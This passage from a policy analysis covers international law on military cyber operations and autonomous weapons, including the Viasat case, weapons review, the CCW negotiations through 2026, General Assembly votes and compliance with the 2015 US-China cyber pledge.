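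These readings lead to different conclusions about the February 2022 cyber operation against Viasat. The company said the intruders had overwritten data in its customers' modems, but that it had found no physical damage and a factory reset could restore the devices. It still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. If an attack requires physical damage, this was probably not one. On the Tallinn majority's reading, it depends on whether the modems had to be replaced or replacing them was just quicker than resetting them. On the French reading it was an attack, so the planners had to weigh the loss of service to civilians across Europe against the advantage of disrupting Ukrainian military communications.

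Biggio and Kastelic work through another case, in which malware wipes two data centres without physically damaging them. One runs military simulations and the other holds social security records. On the narrow reading the attack's planners face few limits, while on the wide reading they may aim only at the military data and may not use malware that spreads uncontrollably into the civilian files. The wide reading also allows the military software itself to be a lawful target, which it cannot be if only the building and its machines count as objects. The law may then require the planners to delete the software instead of bombing the building, if this would bring a similar advantage at less risk to civilians.

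Ireland's main argument for the wide reading is that essential rules might otherwise not cover an operation to shut down civilian electricity or banking, which would defeat the Protocol's purpose. One objection is that the wide reading could bring minor disruptions under rules written for bombing. The French exclusions resolve much of this problem, and when a target is military, the wide reading usually requires planners to consider civilians rather than abandon the operation.

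Biggio and Kastelic found that 24 states had mentioned "attack" in their positions. Twelve took the wide view, six took the narrow view, and six left the question open. Only eleven had addressed whether data is an object. Seven said it is, two said it is not, and two were undecided. These categories are rough. For example, Biggio and Kastelic put New Zealand on the narrow side because it refers to loss of function "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", while the Toolkit puts it on the wide side. Ukraine, which has more experience of cyber operations in war than almost any other country, recently chose a fairly narrow reading in a government green paper. Its reading covers physical damage and loss of function that requires new parts.

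### Legal review of new weapons

Most states agree that existing law also applies to military AI. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to check the legality of a new weapon, means or method of warfare when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. About 174 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The United States is not, but it has reviewed new weapons since the 1970s as a matter of policy.

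The Protocol does not require states to publish their reviews or report that they have a procedure, so there is no reliable count of the states that have one. Researchers have usually found public evidence of a procedure in around twenty states or fewer. Others may review weapons privately, and many that buy few weapons may not have a procedure.

A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by design, and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The reviewer may limit approval to certain uses. The answers for an artillery shell remain valid until someone changes the shell, but software can change every week, and its maker may not be able to predict how retraining will affect its behavior.

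Suppose a legal review approves targeting software that wrongly marks 1% of lorries as rocket launchers. The rules require a new review if a single update raises the error rate by more than half a percentage point. If ten updates each add 0.3 points, the error rate reaches 4% without triggering a review. If the armed force instead compares each version with the one its lawyers approved, the second update triggers a review, because it brings the rate to 1.6%. The numbers are assumed, but a real procedure would need a similar baseline, and testers would have to measure the error rate again after each update.

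It is also unclear which software needs legal review. A program that guides a missile is plainly part of a weapon, but one that recommends targets to an officer may not be. A lawyer could still call it a means or method of warfare. A state that takes the narrower view could leave it unreviewed, even if the officer accepts nearly every target it recommends.

### How much human judgement the rules require

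The rules on distinction and proportionality bind people. *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), by the law lecturer Antonio Coco in Articles of War, notes that a draft text on autonomous weapons likewise describes international humanitarian law as imposing obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines. States disagree about what a person must decide and how close to the moment of firing they must decide it.

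Recognising a tank is partly a technical task, and software may do it well. Judging proportionality is harder to delegate because it means comparing expected civilian deaths with military advantage, which have no common unit. The ICRC concludes that commanders have to be able to foresee and limit a weapon's effects. In 2021 it asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate others by limiting their targets, duration and area of use and by requiring human supervision.

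The United States accepts that people must make the legal judgements but does not accept that the law requires a fixed form of human control. On this view, a commander can make the judgement when launching the weapon if testing and knowledge of the area give good reason to expect lawful results.

If a commander sends ten armed drones to find and destroy tanks on a two-kilometre stretch of closed road over the next half hour, both the ICRC's and the American reading of the law would probably permit it, because the commander knows what is there. If the drones instead search 400 square kilometres for twelve hours without a radio link, they might find a tank beside a column of refugees eight hours after launch. On the ICRC's approach, the launch would probably have been unlawful from the start, because the commander could not assess attacks whose place, time and surroundings were unknown. On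 the American approach, it could be lawful if the commander reasonably expected few civilians and the drones had performed reliably in similar conditions.

Article 57 makes the American approach harder to apply to the second case. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that civilian harm would be excessive, but a commander without a link would not find out. The better reading is that a commander who expects conditions to change has to keep some means of stopping the attack or limit how long it lasts. A state could argue instead that the duty never arises without a link, but that would reward commanders for cutting themselves off from information.

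Neither reading specifies how many seconds an officer must spend reviewing a target that software recommends. The Protocol requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the pressure they are under at the time. A state could explain the phrase by publishing how it staffs these reviews and trains the reviewers, which would be more useful than another general statement that the law applies.

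### The human rights objection

Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, object that this debate relies too heavily on IHL. They work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International and followed the UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026. Most delegations affirmed that human rights law applies but mentioned privacy and free expression only in passing. Delegates treated data as a technical input and seldom asked whether a government had a lawful basis for collecting it. They also paid little attention to companies. The UN's disarmament office ran the meeting and most invited speakers were IHL specialists, which helps explain the emphasis.

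The objection is strongest for conduct before an attack. An army might photograph everyone passing a checkpoint, train facial recognition software on the pictures and later use it to draw up a target list. IHL governs the eventual strikes but has few rules on whether the army may collect, keep and reuse the pictures. Human rights law requires the collection to have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and to be proportionate to that aim. It also applies in peacetime, when armed forces do most of their development and buying.

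Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks states to pass privacy laws that cover their armed forces and to suspend the use of AI for decisions on force, including decision support, until rules exist. It also calls for companies to include binding data-protection terms in military licences. The licensing proposal is the easiest to adopt, since it fits existing contracts. Several armed forces already use the affected AI systems in combat, and their governments are the least likely to agree to a suspension because they would have the most to give up.

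The International Court of Justice has said that IHL determines whether a killing during hostilities is arbitrary, so the right to life adds less to the rules on targeting than the right to privacy adds to the rules on data collection. The United States and Israel also dispute how far their human rights treaties apply abroad. Despite these limits, existing human rights duties are already binding, unlike the voluntary principles on responsible AI. Joris and colleagues suggest also building on civilian AI rules, including the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and the convention excludes national defence, so states would have to adapt these rules for military use.

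### How far positions have converged

States that have published positions agree most on the general framework and the clearest cases. They accept that IHL governs cyber operations in armed conflict, that an operation with violent physical effects is an attack, and that changing another country's election results can be unlawful intervention. According to ComplexDiscovery, no NATO ally's position calls for a new treaty regime on cyber operations. Russia, Iran and Cuba want new binding rules, so states can agree that existing law applies without agreeing that it is enough.

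Views on the disputed cases have also shifted somewhat. In 2017 only a minority of the Tallinn experts thought that disabling a system without physical damage was an attack. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 18 states that had taken a side held this wider view. But those 18 are less than a tenth of the UN's membership, and 12 are far too few to establish an agreed interpretation among the Protocol's parties. The Toolkit's 2024 collection of positions on "attack" includes none from Russia or China, and the United States lists factors to consider without choosing a test.

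Governments agree that existing law applies to military AI but agree on little else. They have published less about how they would judge particular uses, such as how long a system may search autonomously or how an updated model should be reviewed. On cyber operations, enough states have published positions for lawyers to see which ones disagree.

States' clarifications of the law have reduced uncertainty about extreme cyber operations more than about common ones. An allied planner can be confident that burning out a civilian generator is unlawful, but France and the United Kingdom may disagree about whether it is lawful to enter the generator's control network and leave code there. NATO is reviewing its doctrine for cyber operations, which it last issued in 2020, before most allies had published their legal positions. A common text could settle some of these questions within the alliance,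 though states outside it could still disagree.

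## Attempts to negotiate binding treaties

A government that publishes its reading of existing law can later change that reading, and other governments can ignore it. A treaty would bind all its parties to the same text. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and Russia has proposed a treaty on states' use of information and communications technology since 1998, but neither effort has produced a treaty. States did agree on a binding UN convention against cybercrime in 2024.

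### Autonomous weapons talks, 2014 to 2026

In 2013 the CCW's parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017).

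In 2019 the parties endorsed the group's eleven guiding principles. The principles affirm that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under the principles, states should keep the weapons within a responsible chain of command, review new ones for legality, and guard against hacking and theft by terrorists. States should also avoid treating the weapons as people or obstructing peaceful uses of the technology. The eleventh principle, added that year, concerns how people and machines work together over a weapon's life. None of the principles prohibits a weapon or sets a minimum level of human control.

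Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argued that the CCW meetings had failed to produce "even voluntary commitments". This is too harsh if the eleven guiding principles count as commitments, but a state could accept all of them without changing its conduct. The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, also ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Pressure then grew outside the CCW. A chronology by the Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, lists a Caribbean declaration in September 2023 and a West African one in April 2024. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a treaty by 2026. The following month the CCW's parties gave the experts three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations (2025)). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a political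 declaration, so governments that disagreed on which they wanted could accept the same mandate.

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired 30 days of formal meetings over those three years. He introduced a "rolling text" at the second session of 2024 and revised it as delegations commented. The December 2025 version was still provisional, on the understanding that no part had consensus until the whole text did (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)). According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of this text rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 session.

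### The text of September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. The following week, Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

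The report covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing. On the last evening, the chair recorded the group's understanding that coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended (United Nations). If an officer identifies a particular tank formation and sends drones against it, the formation is a "specific group of targets", and the exclusion can apply. If the officer sends the same drones to search a valley for any tank, the system decides which objects to attack, so it is covered.

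Treaty proposals usually prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate all the others. The experts' text does both, but its prohibitions restate existing law, such as the ban on weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military target. Under its more substantive regulations, states should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and keep the ability to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias.

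The ICRC still wants the two bans it proposed in 2021, one on unpredictable autonomous weapons and one on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was dropped from the final text. The ICRC's paper for the last session, ICRC (2026), would also restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature. They could attack a tank but not a house from which soldiers were firing, because software would have to judge how people were using the house at that moment.

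Türkiye joined the consensus on the report on the understanding that its elements create no legal obligations and that each "must" reflects only what a state's existing duties require. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it does not consider itself bound by the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons. It also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. The September text is therefore closer to a joint clarification of existing law than to a draft treaty, although a treaty could use much of its wording.

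### The Seventh Review Conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*). Delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which is based on the adopted final document and the states' working papers.

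The main proposals differed in what the experts would produce and how quickly.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 review conference | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
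| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The seven states argued that the remaining disagreements should be addressed in negotiations and that another round of discussion would only repeat them. Austria had made the same point in September, saying a further "deliberative mandate" would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots also asked for a one-year negotiation (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

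The United States set out its objections in a working paper of 4 November. It argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Russia had given similar reasons in September. It saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions", saying that IHL already applies in full, and it wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. But Russia also called the CCW, where it can veto any decision, the best forum and said that talks elsewhere would be counterproductive.

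The most detailed account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Some of it is second-hand because delegates met behind closed doors. Løvold (2026) writes that earlier in the week a clear majority had backed the protocol with a 2028 deadline, and about a dozen states had supported the one-year version. By Friday the drafters were offering a "framework protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

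The final document asks the experts to produce, by consensus, an instrument that specifies the principles and requirements of IHL for these weapons and how to carry them out. The experts are also to examine whether states need to codify or develop the law further, and to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference endorsed the September elements as the basis for this work. The experts next meet on 1–5 March 2027.

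The choice of verb in a mandate matters less than the campaigners suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly asked a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. But the Assembly had specified a convention, whereas the CCW mandate leaves the legal form open.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", but conceded that Secretary-General Guterres had wanted one finished by the end of 2026 (Anews). She urged countries to start work the following Monday (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the large majority favouring negotiations had sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder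 of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road" (WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

The mandate is a small advance. Until 2026 the experts were collecting elements of an instrument, and now they have to write it and take a position on its legal force. Løvold's complaint that the mandate has "no clear content" is overstated, given what the final document requires. His complaint about the veto is harder to answer, because the experts must adopt their 2028 recommendation by consensus, and Russia or the United States can block a protocol then as they did in November.

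### The General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons

A large majority of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has supported a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Austria has led these resolutions with a group of mostly small and middle-sized states.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | General Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
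| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Due in December |

The Future of Life Institute gives the committee's 2023 vote count as the Assembly's count for adopting its first resolution. The ICRC's figure of 163 states in favour in October 2026 is also from a committee vote, and is seven higher than in the 2025 committee vote.

The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026. Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against the 2026 resolution, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine states that abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted by The Straits Times, describes China's position as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

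In the 2026 resolution, states called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument on these weapons. The ICRC correctly describes this as a call to negotiate, but the word "instrument" again leaves the legal form open. Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. Around 100 countries backed regulation in Geneva, according to Africanews. Over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, but only about a dozen wanted a protocol within a year.

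### Russia's proposals for a cyber treaty

In 1998 Russia raised information security in the First Committee with a draft resolution that pointed towards legal bans on especially dangerous "information weapons". The Assembly adopted a milder resolution without a vote and asked governments for their views. Russia published a full draft convention in 2011, and in 2023, with Belarus, North Korea and a few other states, it submitted an outline of a UN convention to the working group on ICT security. Western governments have opposed all of these proposals.

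One objection to a binding treaty concerns scope. Russia and its partners use the term "information security", which covers content as well as networks. Under the code of conduct they proposed in 2011, states would cooperate to curb information that undermines other countries' political and social stability. A government could use such a clause to justify censorship. This is a strong argument against the Russian texts but not against every treaty, because states could write one that only protected hospitals and power grids from attack.

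Western states also argue that existing law covers cyber operations, so a new treaty would imply a gap in that law and reopen settled points. But some points, such as the law on planted code, are not settled. These states add that nobody could verify compliance with a treaty, but the same is true of the voluntary norms they prefer.

Supporters of a treaty, including Cuba and Iran, answer that a voluntary norm gives the victim no legal claim when another state ignores it. This is correct, but a claim is useful only if the victim can prove who was responsible. Russia's case for binding rules is also weakened by the 2022 attack on Viasat, which the United States and the European Union attributed to Russia and which took place while Russia was calling for those rules.

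Russia has had more success creating forums than gaining support for a treaty. In 2018 the Assembly voted 119 to 46 for Russia's resolution setting up the first open-ended working group. In 2020 it voted 92 to 50 for Russia's resolution setting up the second, although Western states objected that the first group had not yet finished. Both groups worked by consensus, so Russia could put a treaty on the agenda but could not get one adopted. Russia has continued to press for binding rules in the Global Mechanism, which was the subject of its October 2026 draft in the First Committee.

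### Why states could agree on cybercrime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian proposal too. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a drafting committee. The United States and EU members were among those opposed. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024. More than 60 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

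Parties must criminalize certain acts, including breaking into computers, interfering with data and sexually abusing children online. They must be able to preserve electronic evidence and share it with one another, and each must name a contact available at all hours.

Governments found it easier to negotiate a treaty on cybercrime than one on state operations, mainly because a crime treaty restricts the conduct of private people. A government that joins the convention promises to prosecute thieves and fraudsters, which it wants to do anyway, and gives up none of its own capabilities. It also gets regular help obtaining evidence from abroad, where ransomware gangs often keep their servers. Compliance is visible because a state that requests evidence can tell whether it arrives. A treaty on state operations would restrict the agencies that governments most want to leave free, and each party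 would have to trust rivals whose compliance it could not observe.

Negotiators also had models to work from, including the Budapest Convention of 2001 and the UN treaties on organised crime and corruption. The procedure helped too, because no single government could block the text. If consensus failed, the committee could adopt it by a two-thirds majority. In the last session Iran called votes to delete several human rights provisions, and the committee rejected the deletions by wide margins. Western governments that had opposed the project had a reason to stay and shape the text, because the majority could have finished it without them.

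Human rights groups and technology companies still object to the treaty. States can use it to request evidence on any offence punishable by at least four years in prison, which in some countries includes criticising the government. A state may, but does not have to, refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions.

The convention does little about hackers who work for a government, since that government is unlikely to prosecute them or hand over the evidence. It shows that states with opposed views of the internet can conclude a treaty on ICT, but it is weak evidence that they could agree to limit their own operations.

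### Blinding lasers and the CCW route

The CCW has produced one ban on a new kind of weapon before armies used it widely. At the First Review Conference in Vienna in October 1995, the parties adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, and agreed not to transfer such weapons to anyone. China had been marketing a laser that could damage eyesight, and the United States was developing similar systems until shortly before the agreement. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and nobody has documented widespread use of blinding lasers in war.

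Some of that success may be due to the weapon itself, which offered commanders few advantages over a rifle and horrified the public. The protocol is also narrow. It does not cover blindness caused incidentally by other military lasers, such as range-finders, and it has no inspections. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because their military value is already clear and engineers can add autonomy to many weapons.

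Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose an additional protocol without waiting for the experts, and a conference must meet if a majority of the parties (65 of 128) agree. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the experts' text, although such a declaration is not a formal request for a conference. The parties would still adopt a protocol by consensus, so any party could block it.

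### Landmines and the route outside

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took the issue outside the CCW after its parties tightened the existing protocol on mines in May 1996 but did not prohibit them. In October, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Willing states drafted the treaty in a series of meetings and finished it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

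The Mine Ban Treaty took effect in March 1999. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. The treaty also influenced some states that did not join. The United States, for example, made almost no use of anti-personnel mines for three decades, although it approved supplying them to Ukraine in November 2024.

Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn from the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

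日本時事新聞 makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons, that a treaty might bind Japan but not its neighbours, since North Korea and Russia voted against the 2026 resolution and China abstained. In 2024 the Japanese government called for effective but not legally binding rules agreed among all the relevant states. For states with no hostile neighbour fielding such weapons, as in much of Latin America and the Pacific, a treaty without the major powers would have fewer drawbacks and could still discourage suppliers and set terms for purchases.

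The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent for combining the two routes. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on its final text. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. If the CCW experts produce an instrument by 2028 and one or two states block its adoption as a protocol, the majority could also take that text to the General Assembly. Military lawyers from the United States and Russia would then have helped draft the treaty, even if neither country joined it.

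## What states did after making voluntary commitments

Nobody is negotiating a treaty on state cyber operations, and the CCW experts have until 2028 to write an instrument on autonomous weapons. For now, most of the specific limits that states have accepted in both fields are promises that no court can enforce.

### Measuring compliance

Security firms supply much of the evidence on cyber operations by counting the intrusions they find in their customers' networks. Governments add more when they publicly blame another state for an operation, and research institutes compile both kinds of report into incident databases. No firm counts uses of military AI, so researchers rely on published doctrine and on reporting from wars.

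All of these sources have large gaps. A security firm sees only its own customers, and its count can fall because intruders have stopped or because they have become harder to find. If intruders break into 60 companies a month and learn to hide better, so that a firm detects a tenth of the break-ins instead of half, its count drops from 30 to 6 even though the number of break-ins is the same. Governments name culprits when it suits their diplomacy, so a rise in accusations may reflect a new policy rather than more hacking.

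Databases often count different kinds of events together. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatches from the front lines of Russia-linked cyberattacks on Europe* cites more than 150 Russia-linked incidents since 2022, a total that includes sabotage, cyberattacks and influence operations. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, a UNIDIR report (Mraz 2026), gives a figure of over 420 million cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in a year, most of which must have been automated attempts. Neither total can show whether a state kept its commitments.

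Even perfect counts of hacking incidents would not show whether a pledge changed a government's behavior, because nobody can observe what it would have done without the pledge. Hacking may fall after a pledge for other reasons, or rise by less than it would have without one.

### The US-China pledge of 2015

At a summit in Washington on 25 September 2015, Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama said their governments would not "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015). Both governments could therefore still spy for national security, even on private companies, without breaking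 it.

The two sides also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers were to review the quality of those answers twice a year, with a hotline for disputes. By the end of 2015, officials had agreed on guidelines for the requests and planned a joint exercise, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*. The Trump administration held one meeting of a successor dialogue, in October 2017, and no regular series followed.

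The main count of intrusions comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security firm FireEye. It covers 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests. Of these break-ins, 182 hit American networks. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, written by someone who worked on the study, gives approximate levels for the graph's main stages.

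| Period | Active operations | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | More than 60 | FireEye's Mandiant unit publicly identifies a Chinese army hacking unit |
| Early 2015 | Just over 30 | The United States has charged five army officers (May 2014); Xi is centralising control of cyber forces |
| Around the pledge | About two dozen | Obama authorises sanctions (April 2015) and threatens to use them (September) |
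| After the pledge | A handful | China creates a unified cyber force (December 2015) |

These figures cover more than the pledge did. FireEye counted any successful remote entry into a network, whether or not the intruder took anything or meant to help a company. It also counted the operations active in each month, so an intrusion that lasted a year appears twelve times, and quicker detection alone would lower the total. FireEye acknowledged that its view varied by region with its customer base. It wrote that it often could not tell economic from security espionage without knowing how the thief used the data. Navigation technology, for example, is useful to both an airline and an air force.

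### Why the intrusions fell

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. The decline also extended to organisations in 25 other countries, most of which had no comparable promise from China at the time. This points to causes inside China or to pressure that affected Chinese hacking generally.

One such cause was Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption. Some Chinese groups worked for hire on the side and broke into Chinese companies, according to The Cipher Brief, so Xi had his own reasons to rein them in. China formally created a unified cyber force too late for that to explain the fall, but Xi had begun to centralise control by early 2014.

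American pressure fits the timing of the decline at least as well. The United States charged the five officers in May 2014, just as the decline began. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that FireEye found the steepest drop in the summer before Xi's visit, when Washington was preparing sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* records that Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" nine days before the agreement. FireEye also suggested that China might have reduced its activity to avoid embarrassment during the visit.

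Better concealment probably explains part of the fall in detected Chinese intrusions. American intelligence officials thought that much of the hacking had moved from the army to the intelligence agencies, which could more easily claim a security purpose (China Digital Times, *Chinese Hacking Activity Despite Continued Threats*, 2016). These agencies were also more careful. But concealment could explain the whole decline only if FireEye had missed about nine in ten of the intrusions it would previously have found. FireEye saw no coordinated change of tactics, although it could check only the groups it could still see.

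The effect of the pledge is hard to separate from that of the threatened sanctions, because China probably made the pledge partly to avoid them. Intrusions stayed low after the visit, whereas a pause made only for show would have ended then. The agreement probably did little to cause the decline but helped sustain it for a time.

### When the pledge broke down

Apparent breaches began almost immediately. The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 3* (2017) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike detected at least seven Chinese attacks aimed at the intellectual property of American technology and pharmaceutical companies, starting the day after the announcement. FireEye found that 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In several cases it saw no data theft, and others involved military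 projects, which the pledge did not cover.

In 2018 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center reported that Chinese activity continued "at lower volumes than existed before" the agreement (*Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace*, 2018). Most of the operations that officials and companies had detected against American industry targeted defence contractors or firms whose products support communications networks. The volume data do not support the claim in RUSI's commentary on the UN norms that the agreement collapsed "after a few months", when Chinese entities resumed commercial spying without American objection. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* criticised press coverage that presented the centre's report as evidence of a growing threat.

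RUSI's word "collapsed" is easier to defend if it means that China did not stop all commercial theft. In 2017 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Boyusec, a Chinese company that apparently worked for the Ministry of State Security. Its alleged victims included Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, and prosecutors stressed that the satellite-positioning technology taken from Trimble had no military use. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) nevertheless found fairly limited public evidence of operations that plainly broke the pledge's terms, but warned that public information shows only a fraction of the activity.

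In December 2018 the United States charged two men from the hacking group APT10, which had allegedly reached companies in at least a dozen countries by breaking into the firms that manage their computer systems. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the activity violated China's 2015 commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain said it also broke a separate 2015 promise to London, and that the campaign had been under way since at least 2016 (UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*). If that date is right, a state-backed group was breaking the pledge within about a year, while the overall number of intrusions remained low.

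RUSI attributes the failure to a disagreement over what counts as national security. Both governments accepted spying on companies for security reasons, but China argued that building up its technology base was itself a security goal. On that view, almost any theft of advanced technology could qualify as spying for security reasons.

### Damage to infrastructure

Under UN norm (f), states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its service in breach of international law. The General Assembly endorsed the report containing the norm on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers remotely opened switches at Ukrainian substations and cut power to about 230,000 people for several hours.

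| Case | Does norm (f) clearly cover it? | Who objected, and how | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 and 2016 | Probably; most states would treat the outages as unlawful | Ukraine blamed Russia; the United States and Britain later named its military intelligence service, the GRU | US charges against six GRU officers in October 2020 |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Yes for infrastructure in Ukraine; doubtful for accidental victims elsewhere | Britain, the United States and others blamed Russia in February 2018; Britain cited Ukrainian sovereignty | US sanctions in 2018 and EU sanctions in 2020 |
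| Viasat, February 2022 | Depends on disputed readings of the law of war | The EU cited the expectations of responsible behaviour that all UN members had set | No penalty separable from sanctions over the invasion |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023 | No; the intruders damaged nothing | The United States and its allies blamed China and published technical warnings | The FBI removed malware from hundreds of routers; China denied involvement |
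| Poland's energy system, December 2025 | Yes, if Russia was responsible | Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service, the FSB, in July 2026 | Attribution and security advice |

NotPetya was malware that spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and destroyed data at banks, ministries and energy companies. It then reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and many others, and the damage is commonly put at about $10 billion. The norm covers intentional harm, so Russia, which denies responsibility, could argue that nobody intended to harm Maersk. A more useful norm would also cover the release of malware that its makers cannot contain.

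The Viasat outage also cut remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Norm (f) covers only unlawful operations, so whether it applies to this harm depends on what counts as an attack in war, which is unsettled.

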